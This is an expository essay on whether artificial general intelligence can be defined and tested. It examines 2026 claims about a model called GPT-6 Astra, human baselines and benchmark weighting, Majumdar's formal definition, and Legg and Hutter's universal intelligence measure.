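# Artificial general intelligence and distributed cognition: can human-level machine intelligence be defined?

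## Two ways of describing what AI is changing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. Many researchers, companies and journalists describe current progress in AI as leading to such a machine. Researchers in a different tradition, rooted in anthropology and cognitive science, observe that people do much of their thinking with instruments, written records, colleagues and institutions. On this view, people and these resources already form a system that thinks, and the aim is to study how adding AI changes that system.

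### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans*. Brockman also said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left them to decide whether Astra qualified, but said he personally thought it did. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials.

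Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. A commercial interest does not make a claim false, but Huang's wording was imprecise. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported that Huang had already said in March, before Astra's launch, that AGI had been achieved. Resharing Huang's later post, Brockman wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). If three successive models can mark the milestone equally well, nobody has specified when it is reached.

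OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with one another. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) collected three answers they gave within about ten days, including Brockman's. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who leads its research, said the company had covered 80% of the distance. A percentage assumes a fixed endpoint, and the three men were evidently not using the same one.

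The AGI Society, an association of researchers with its own conference and journal, gave the fullest reply on 10 September in its review *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society objected that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. This odd mix includes the Coffee Test, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, as well as psychometric tests, Atari games, robot control, the crash rates of driverless cars, and the length of the tasks that a model can finish unaided.

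Only some of the society's evidence for Astra comes from testing the model directly. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society separated its findings into direct evaluations of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. It had no direct result for Astra even on the Turing test, the best known of all, and could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The same was true of the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to originate something that its designers cannot explain through its design.

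Many of the direct results OpenAI published concern mathematics or work at a computer. It reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks in real software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers multi-step workflows.

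The society concluded from this that the published evidence does not yet justify calling Astra AGI. This is a much weaker claim than saying that Astra is not AGI, because a gap in the table means that nobody has reported a result, and a model might pass a test that no one has given it. Filling every gap would not settle the question either. As the society states, researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so they do not agree on which rows of the table should decide it.

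The society was also careful about which system it credited. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. It attributed the proof to a more capable internal model and said it had used Astra to formalise and verify the result. The society therefore declined to credit Astra with the discovery, reasoning that abilities spread over several AI systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

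Other commentators did name a standard, and their verdicts depended on it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus judged that Astra managed one or two. The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, complaining that Marcus had abandoned a definition he helped to develop for a list of feats, several of which look more like superintelligence. Forrester classed Astra as an early form of AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools, but conceded, as Diario TI notes, that the learning stays within a single session and the collaboration remains unreliable.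 Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales used a stricter standard than Forrester's, which was matching all human cognitive capabilities. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had met it, and that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

Marcus, Walsh and the Forrester analysts could accept all of Astra's published scores and still disagree. More testing would narrow their dispute only if they first agreed on what they were testing for.

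### From Turing's game to the term "AGI"

AI researchers have been replacing vague questions with tests since the field began. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing judged the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to be worth arguing over and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to decide which is which. If the judge cannot reliably tell them apart, the machine passes. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

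Unlike the claims of September 2026, Turing's forecast could be checked by someone other than the person who made it. But the check would show only whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did so decisively in 2025, and that the news drew little attention. To explain this, the article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine achieves it, in order to keep something for themselves.

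A less psychological explanation is that a test can turn out to be easier than the ability it was supposed to reveal, and people may learn this only when something passes it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. Spectators who stopped believing that the horse could do arithmetic had not moved the goalposts. It is hard to tell in a given case whether critics have learned something about the test or merely dislike the result. Critics who wrote down a standard in advance are in a much better position to show that it is the former.

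The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College for the following summer. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it", a phrase repeated in many histories, including IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. Their plan was to describe intelligence precisely and then build the machine. Over the following decades researchers made most of their progress on specific jobs, such as playing chess or supporting a medical diagnosis, where they could say what a good result looked like. They had no comparable standard for intelligence as a whole and tended to list abilities instead. For example, Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*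 recounts that in 1970 Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

By 2000, people were calling both chess programs and spam filters "AI". A group of researchers who still wanted to build a thinking machine were planning a book and needed a title that would distinguish their aim. In an e-mail discussion around 2002, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Ben Goertzel, another member of the group, popularised the phrase through the book, which came out in 2007. Around 2005, the physicist Mark Gubrud, a stranger to the group, joined its online discussions and said that he had already used the term. He had used it in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the dangers of new technology, but hardly anyone had noticed. The 2002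 date is less certain than the 1997 one because the account of the e-mails rests largely on Legg's own recollection, as retold by Huxiu.

The group around Goertzel and Legg put the emphasis on "general". "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He and his colleagues expected machines to reach that level and continue past it. Musser distinguishes how widely a system can apply its intelligence from how well it does any one thing. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were already general even though they could barely put a sentence together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models, a view he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig published in 2023. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the AGI community, thinks today's systems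 still fall short, because a truly intelligent machine would be more compact, would have read far less than people have, and would learn better from what it read.

AGI now usually means generality at human level or above, which combines the two dimensions. This makes the term more vivid but harder to define, because a comparison with people, which generality alone doesn't require, has to specify which people, doing what, and with what help.

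### A ship's position and the other description

When a naval ship moves close to land, its crew fixes its position every few minutes. In the traditional method, sailors on either side of the ship sight landmarks and read off their compass bearings. Another sailor records the bearings and the time, and a plotter draws the bearings as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. No single member of the team computes that position, and the surveyors who made the chart did part of the calculation long before the voyage. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied such a team at sea, treated the crew with its instruments and procedures as one system that remembers and computes, an approach now known as distributed cognition. Suppose the navy then installs an electronic receiver that finds the position by itself. One can ask whether the receiver does better than the sailors it replaces,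 or whether the ship now runs aground less often. The second question depends on what the remaining crew do with the receiver and whether they notice when it is wrong.

### Terms for the comparison

A task here is a piece of work with a given starting point and some way of telling whether the result is good, such as filling in an online form from a set of records. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. On the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes, according to Business Standard. These figures compare one machine with another. To compare a machine with people, the tester needs a human baseline, which is a particular statistic, such as the median, of the results of particular people who attempted the same tasks. If the tester uses the best person's result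 instead of the median, a machine that scored above the baseline may now score below it.

A language model on its own produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it the task, stores its notes and carries out the actions it chooses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, so such a score measures the model and its harness together.

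The last term is the unit of analysis, the thing to which someone ascribes an ability. It may be a model, a model with its harness, a person, a crew with its charts, or an entire company. The AGI Society settled on a unit of analysis when it refused to credit Astra with another model's proof, and Hutchins chose a different one when he studied the navigation team instead of the navigator.

People who think in terms of AGI ask whether a machine can do what a human can, so they need a human baseline. Those who think in terms of distributed cognition ask what a system of people and machines can do that it could not do before. They compare the system with its own past, which does not require a threshold for "human level".

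The answers can differ even for one user and one model. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he could not do himself, but that it works faster than he does and he gets more done with it.

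## What a claim of human-level intelligence has to specify

Nobody can check a claim that a machine has reached human level until its author specifies the system, the tasks and the weight of each, the people it is compared with, the measure of success and how often the machine must meet it, and the resources the machine and the people may each use.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds several of these gaps in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks". It also tests one stylised claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held under the task-performance family but not under three others, and it could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose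 the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and presents the exercise as a demonstration that still needs independent checking.

### The five things

A claim of human-level intelligence has to specify the harness as well as the model, because the model's name alone does not fully identify the system. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra, for example, were very different depending on the harness.

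A claim of human-level intelligence has to specify how much each task counts, as well as which tasks are included. Averaging all the questions in a benchmark gives each question the same weight, so a subject with twice as many questions as another counts twice as much, whether or not anyone intended that.

The human baseline is often vague. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a "superhuman" result on many benchmarks means that the model beat people's average accuracy. That average depends on who took the test, and chemists and the general public would have very different averages on a chemistry test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, therefore requires developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers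 must also report the statistical uncertainty of the human result and explain any difference in how they summarise the human and model scores.

A performance measure needs a reliability threshold, the minimum success rate at which a system counts as able to do a task. A model that fills in an expenses form correctly eight times in ten meets a threshold of 50% or 80%, but not 99%. If someone has to check all ten forms to find the two with errors, the model may save very little work.

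The last item is the resource budget, which covers time, computation, practice and tools. Someone comparing Astra with office workers on OSWorld 2.0 would have to decide whether the workers also get the 40 minutes per task that Astra took, and whether they can practise with the software first. Cost matters too, because a machine that matches an accountant at a hundred times the price is at human level only if price is ignored.

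### An invented example with three tasks

Suppose a machine and a typical adult attempt three kinds of task, each scored out of 100. The numbers here are invented.

| | Coding | Household planning | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's score | 95 | 40 | 60 |
| Typical adult's score | 20 | 90 | 85 |
| A software company's weights | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A family's weights | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

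With the company's weights, the machine averages 82.5 (0.7 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.2 × 60) and the adult averages 40. With the family's weights, the adult leads by 81.5 to 51.5. Equal weights, which might look like a neutral compromise, produce a tie at 65.

The company and the family can agree on a winner even if they use different weights. The machine leads whenever coding has more than 40% of the weight and trails whenever coding has less than 25%. Between those figures, the result depends on how they split the remaining weight between planning and puzzles.

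A stricter rule uses no weights and requires the machine to score at least as high as the adult on every task. The machine fails because it scores 40 to the adult's 90 on planning and 60 to the adult's 85 on puzzles. The adult would also fail if required to match the machine on every task, because the adult scores 20 on coding.

The company and the family could not settle whose weights are right by doing more testing, because they want different things from the machine. Aguilera Briones says arguments about AGI persist because of a similar difference in what people value.

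### Majumdar's notation

In a preprint of 2026, Majumdar wrote claims of this kind as a formula:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

It reads "A is an AGI, given T, μ, Π and B". A is the agent being tested. T is the family of tasks, and μ (mu) is a probability distribution that gives the chance of drawing each task, which serves the same purpose as the weights in the example. Π (capital pi) is the performance measure, which scores the agent on each task. For most of the theorems, the score lies between 0 and 1. B is the budget.

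An agent must meet nine conditions to count as an AGI under this definition. The one Majumdar uses most is breadth. On a task drawn at random according to μ, the agent must score at least θ (theta, the pass mark) with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the share of failures the definition tolerates. With the company's weights from the example, suppose the pass mark is 50 and the tolerance is 10%. The machine passes on coding and puzzles, which together carry 90% of the weight, so it just meets the condition. If the company raises the pass mark to 65, the machine passes only on coding, which carries 70% of the weight, so it fails the condition even though its average is still 82.5.

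Four more conditions complete the core of the definition. The agent must become competent at a new task after limited practice, carry over what it learned from earlier tasks, combine two tasks it can do separately, and keep most of its performance when a tester alters a task in permitted ways. Majumdar adds requirements for autonomy, tool use, well-calibrated confidence and respect for constraints. Oddly, an agent that already scored perfectly without tools would not qualify, because tools must raise its average score by a set margin.

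Majumdar objects that comparisons with human intelligence lack a formal baseline, and none of the symbols in the definition stands for a human. A claim of *human-level* intelligence therefore has to add a human baseline, through either the pass mark or the performance measure. A single pass mark works badly in the example, because the adult's scores range from 20 to 90. It is better to redefine Π so that the machine gets 1 on tasks where it at least equals the adult and 0 on the others. The machine's success rate is then the weight on coding, which is 70% for the company and 10% for the family. The claim must also specify a budget for the adult, since B limits only the agent.

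### Generality depends on the choice of tasks

Majumdar first shows that the same agent can count as an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof assumes only that the agent scores higher on one task than on another. If the pass mark is set between those two scores, the agent passes under a distribution that puts all the weight on the first task and fails under one that puts it all on the second.

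The proof relies on distributions that contain a single task, which can't measure generality. It shows that some pair of distributions will give different results for an uneven agent, but not that two reasonable ones will. In the invented example they do, since a company and a family could both defend their weights. But if the machine had scored 95, 92 and 88, it would have beaten the adult under every weighting, and nobody would have needed to state the weights.

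Majumdar goes further and concludes that there is no distribution-independent notion of AGI, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, by which all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. But the same preprint also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's average under the least favourable weights equals its score on its worst task. An agent that reaches the pass mark on its worst task therefore reaches it under every weighting. This is a definite standard that doesn't depend on the weights, and its human-level version is the rule "at least equal on every task".

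Majumdar accepts that worst-case standards are well defined, but rejects them because adding one hostile task to the list can overturn the verdict. This is a good reason to think such standards are too strict for most purposes, and it means that someone still has to specify the list of tasks. But it does not make a claim without task weights meaningless.

### Small changes in the tasks

The second result concerns an agent that meets the breadth condition but fails at some task in T. Majumdar constructs a new distribution by moving a little weight from the other tasks to the failed one. Once that task's weight exceeds the tolerated share of failures, the agent no longer meets the condition. Majumdar measures the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set of tasks.

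The preprint describes the necessary change as "arbitrarily small", but the theorem covers only changes larger than δ. The closer an agent's failure rate already is to the tolerance, the less change it can withstand. With a tolerance of 10%, an agent that fails on 2% of tasks keeps its breadth through any shift of less than eight percentage points, while an agent that fails on 9.9% can lose it after a shift of slightly more than 0.1 points.

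With a pass mark of 50, the machine in the example is exactly at the failure limit under the company's weights. If the company moves one percentage point of weight from coding to planning, failures rise to 11% and the machine stops being "general". The cut-off causes this change, since the machine's abilities are the same and its average falls only from 82.5 to 81.95. On a scale of 0 to 100, a one-point shift in the distribution can never change the average by more than one point. A tester who publishes the average and failure rate along with the yes or no gives readers a much more stable description.

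Shifts matter in practice because people use machines on tasks that the testers did not anticipate. Majumdar uses the term "cliff set" for a group of tasks on which performance collapses. A user whose work moves into a cliff set will get poor results, however good the average was. But the theorem does not estimate how likely such a move is. It shows that a task on which the agent fails will hurt average performance if the task becomes common enough.

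A companion theorem on robustness is wrong as stated. The robustness condition allows serious drops in performance on a stated share of tasks, but Majumdar argues that it fails if a permitted alteration causes such drops on any share, however small. An agent whose performance drops seriously on 1% of tasks still satisfies a condition that allows 5%, so the argument works only when the tolerance is zero.

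### What practice on some tasks reveals about others

Majumdar's third result is about transfer, the benefit that practice on some tasks brings to others. It relies on a bound from Xu and Raginsky's *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017). A learning algorithm may do well on its training examples partly because it has fitted their peculiarities, and it will then do worse on new ones. The bound limits this difference in performance using mutual information, which here measures how much the algorithm's output reveals about the particular examples it trained on.

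In Majumdar's version, an agent practises on n tasks drawn independently from μ. On average, the gap between its score on those tasks and its score on fresh tasks from the same distribution is at most √(2I/n), where I is the mutual information between the practice tasks and the resulting agent. If I is 1, measured using natural logarithms, the bound is 0.1, or ten points out of 100, after 200 practice tasks, and one point after 20,000.

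The theorem does not support the claim in the preprint's abstract that it rules out "unbounded generalization across task families". Both the practice tasks and the fresh tasks come from the same μ, so the theorem doesn't cover a machine that practises on coding and then has to plan a household's week. It also limits only the difference between the practice score and the fresh-task score, so an agent could score 99 out of 100 on both and the bound would still hold.

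Majumdar also misreads the bound, which permits a smaller gap between practice scores and performance on fresh tasks when I is small. Practice scores are then a better guide to that performance, but the preprint concludes that gains in practice cannot reliably certify broad transfer. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) draws the usual conclusion from Xu and Raginsky's work, that a learned result generalises better the less it relies on its training data. A machine that can absorb very little may well gain very little from practice, but then its practice scores will be low too.

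### Certifying every machine and testing one

Fourth, Majumdar argues that even with T, μ, Π and B all fixed, no computer program can correctly decide for every agent, given its description, whether it is an AGI. The argument applies Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The reason goes back to Turing, who showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever finish. Suppose a program could infallibly certify whether an agent is an AGI. For any program P, someone could write an agent that runs P and, once P has finished, behaves exactly like a known AGI. This agent is an AGI if P finishes, but if P runs forever it is not, because it never gets past running P. The certifier could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes,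 which Turing showed to be impossible.

This construction needs an agent that can wait forever, which Majumdar's definition excludes. The budget B limits time and computation, so an agent that uses it up waiting for P has failed the task. If the list of tasks is finite and the budget sets a hard limit on the number of steps, a tester can in principle run the agent on every task until it finishes or reaches the limit, and then compute the scores. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a test, so Majumdar can apply the theorem only by setting aside the kind of limit that the definition was designed to include.

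Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, discuss the similar problem of whether an AI system's outputs will always satisfy a fixed judge of what is acceptable. They agree that no verifier can settle this for arbitrary systems. But if a system always halts and takes inputs of a fixed length, say L bits, a verifier can in principle check all 2^L of them. This is infeasible in practice even for short inputs. At 300 bits, less than forty characters of text, there are already more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems out of parts already proved acceptable, and they repeat this recommendation in the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

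Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this is not enough. A verifier can settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though the computation may be impossibly long. But no algorithm can provide a guarantee that covers *all* finite systems at once, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this wider guarantee is the one that matters, because an AGI would rewrite itself and a certificate for one version would not cover the next. The argument defines AGI as a system that can run any computation and modify itself without limit, which includes no human baseline. It also concerns safety, not whether a system counts as an AGI, so it bears on Majumdar's preprint only indirectly.

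Majumdar also argues that if no program can certify AGI in general, no agent can either, so any self-improvement scheme that relies on an agent certifying itself or its successor is "ill-posed". That conclusion would follow if the agent had to judge every possible successor without error. But the agent could test one particular successor on a sample of tasks, as a human engineer would, or make only changes whose effects it can prove.

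People can also test a machine today by sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population and estimates how far the test score may lie from the score on the whole population. For tasks scored pass or fail, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. If a machine succeeds on 820 of 1,000 tasks, the interval runs from about 79.6% to 84.4%, so the tester cannot yet claim a reliability of at least 80%. With the same success rate on 4,000 tasks, the interval runs from about 80.8% to 83.2%, which supports the claim.

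This formula assumes that the tasks are independent. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has several questions on each passage, and when Miller allowed for this, the standard error roughly tripled. Small tests need different methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and uses a benchmark with 20 questions as an example. The formula would give a machine that answered all 20 correctly a standard error of zero, although a machine with a true success rate of 86% would do the same about one time in twenty.

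A tester can compare a machine with people by giving both the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one. Miller recommends this for comparing two models, because models tend to do badly on the same questions, which cancels out some of the noise. That advantage may disappear when a machine is compared with people. In the invented example, the machine is weakest where the adult is strongest, so the difference between them varies more from task to task and the tester needs a larger sample of tasks.

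Another of Majumdar's theorems is supposed to show that, if the task distribution could be anything at all, nobody can reliably tell whether an agent meets the definition by watching it on a finite number of sampled tasks. The proof compares a distribution on which the agent never fails with one on which it fails more often than the tolerance allows. But a modest sample can tell those two apart. With a tolerance of 10%, the chance that the agent would pass all of 100 sampled tasks under the second distribution is less than one in 37,000. However, no sample of fixed size can reliably separate failure rates arbitrarily close to the limit, such as 9.99% and 10.01%, just as a poll cannot reliably call a very close election.

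A more serious limitation of sampling is that the tasks have to come from the distribution the claim is about. Miller's larger population of questions is hypothetical, and benchmark compilers rarely draw questions at random from anyone's actual work. A high score on research mathematics, with a narrow confidence interval, supports a claim about similar mathematics problems, but adding more of those problems to the test wouldn't make the score evidence about office work.

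Majumdar's results therefore count against claims that omit the tasks, the measure or the budget, such as Huang's "AGI has arrived", but claims that state all three can still be tested. The same applies to forecasts. Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors" because AGI has no threshold independent of the tasks, but a forecaster can specify a threshold. For example, Aguilera Briones cites a survey that asked experts when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This question includes a human baseline and a cost condition, and it doesn't need to weight the tasks because it covers all of them. A date given in answer is therefore meaningful, even if it is badly wrong.

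## Defining general intelligence by a formula

In the invented example, the software company and the family reached different verdicts because each weighted the tasks differently. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without a list of human tasks. Shane Legg had suggested the term AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of an ideal agent. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula. They wanted to measure a person, a dog, a fly and a chatbot on the same scale.

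### A sum over all computable environments

In this theory, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually detect this and change its guess. Chess, a maze or an expenses form fits the same pattern, as long as someone can specify when to give the reward.

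The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π (pi). The sum runs over all environments, and μ stands for a single environment, not a distribution as in Majumdar's notation. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and it never exceeds 1. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight.

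K(μ), known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short loop prints it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a trillion, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

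Simple environments weigh more because Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations, Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. If an IQ test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits all four numbers but gives 58 as the next one. The data allow both answers, so test-takers score by preferring the simpler pattern, and the weights reward the same preference on average. The weights depend on how simple an environment is rather than how easy it is, since a complex environment can be easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

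Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very low Υ. It would earn a high reward in chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards would score higher. The highest score belongs to Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, which no computer can run. It considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how people would score, but suggest that a human's score may not be that high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. The measure is therefore not biased towards people, but a high score might have little to do with what Walsh or Marcus would call human-level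 intelligence.

### Why nobody can compute K

One could try to find K for a string by running every shorter program to see whether it prints the string. Some of these programs will run forever, and Turing showed that there is no general way to tell which.

No cleverer method can compute K either. Suppose that a program of 100,000 bits could compute K for any string. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a K above a million. But no program under a million bits can print that string, which is a contradiction. Finding a short program for a string shows that its K is small, but *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites a 1974 result of Gregory Chaitin that rules out verifying that K is large.

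Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition. They defend the definition by comparing it with that of randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one that no program can compress, although in practice they can only check a sequence for a finite number of patterns. If they defined randomness by those checks instead, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of a definition, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs to know whether a machine has reached the target.

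### Why there has to be some weighting

A measure of intelligence needs unequal weights, even though they bias it. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show why. Suppose an agent sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. There are eight possible strings, and with equal weights any rule is right on exactly four of them, because each pair of digits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another. The rule "repeat the last digit" therefore does no better than its opposite. If 000 and 111 each have a weight of a quarter and the other six strings share the remaining half equally, the repeating rule is right two thirds of the time and its opposite one third.

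If all problems count equally, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no agent is better than any other, and the word "intelligent" has no use. Critics have taken the theorems to mean that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, while their measure weights environments unequally, as it must because there are infinitely many of them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) likewise states the theorem for a uniform distribution, and notes that people often cite it to argue that researchers should give up on general-purpose algorithms and work on specific domains.

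Giving all strings equal weight is also a strange assumption about the world, because it implies that nearly everything is noise. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems actually occur, and that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple.

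Legg and Hutter can accept Majumdar's point that a verdict on AGI depends on the task distribution, but they need a distribution that everyone has reason to accept, whatever they want from a machine. Legg and Hutter appeal to simplicity, which not everyone accepts as a reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments.

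### The choice of reference machine

A more serious objection is that the weights depend on the reference machine. Describing a maze takes a shorter program in a language with a built-in command for mazes than in one designed for music.

Suppose that on one machine a maze environment has a K of 1 and a melody environment has a K of 3. (Real programs are far longer.) The weights are then 1/2 and 1/8. An agent that earns the full reward in the maze and nothing elsewhere scores 1/2, and an agent that does the same with the melody scores 1/8, so the maze agent is four times as intelligent by this formula. If the same two agents are scored on another machine, where the melody has a K of 1 and the maze a K of 3, the melody agent is four times as intelligent.

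A theorem limits the effect of such a switch. Any reference machine can simulate any other with a suitable translating program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of that program. In the example, K changes by at most two bits, but two bits change a weight by a factor of four, which was enough to turn a ratio of four to one into one to four. Even a very short translating program of 100 bits allows each weight to change by a factor of about 10^30.

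Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the measure can be skewed by the choice of reference machine. They constructed an environment that gives no reward ever again if an agent's first action is the same as AIXI's, and the full reward if it is any other. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. On that machine AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can be brought as close to the maximum score as one likes by choosing a suitable reference machine. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

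The choice of machine does much less harm when the task is only to predict. A predictor with odd starting weights makes a limited number of extra mistakes before the data correct its weights, but an agent that has to act may never see the data that would do so. Leike and Hutter construct a version of AIXI whose starting weights make it expect zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary routine. As long as it expects a small reward from the routine, the agent sticks to it and never tests whether departing would really end its rewards.

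Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If a rival acts differently from an agent at some point, there is an environment that gives full reward for the agent's action and none for the rival's. If one agent did beat another in this way, no change of reference machine could reverse their order, because the order would not depend on the weights. This kind of rule gave a definite standard for a finite list of tasks, but it cannot rank any agents across all computable environments.

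Legg and Hutter had anticipated part of the problem. They conceded that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents, and proposed allowing only simple machines. They expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how briefly machines can simulate one another, and found that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. One could instead require that the machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs, but someone would have to choose the standard. Such a rule might not exclude much either. The machine that makes AIXI stick to a routine can simulate an ordinary one with about ten extra bits, if the agent abandons its routine only when it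 expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

These rigged machines, like the single-task distributions in Majumdar's first proof, don't show that two sensible choices would disagree about two capable agents. But nobody has proved that sensible choices would agree, or even said exactly which choices are sensible. Anyone can make the measure definite by naming a machine, such as a particular programming language. That person has then chosen the weights, as the company and the family did, but with much less idea of what the choice favours.

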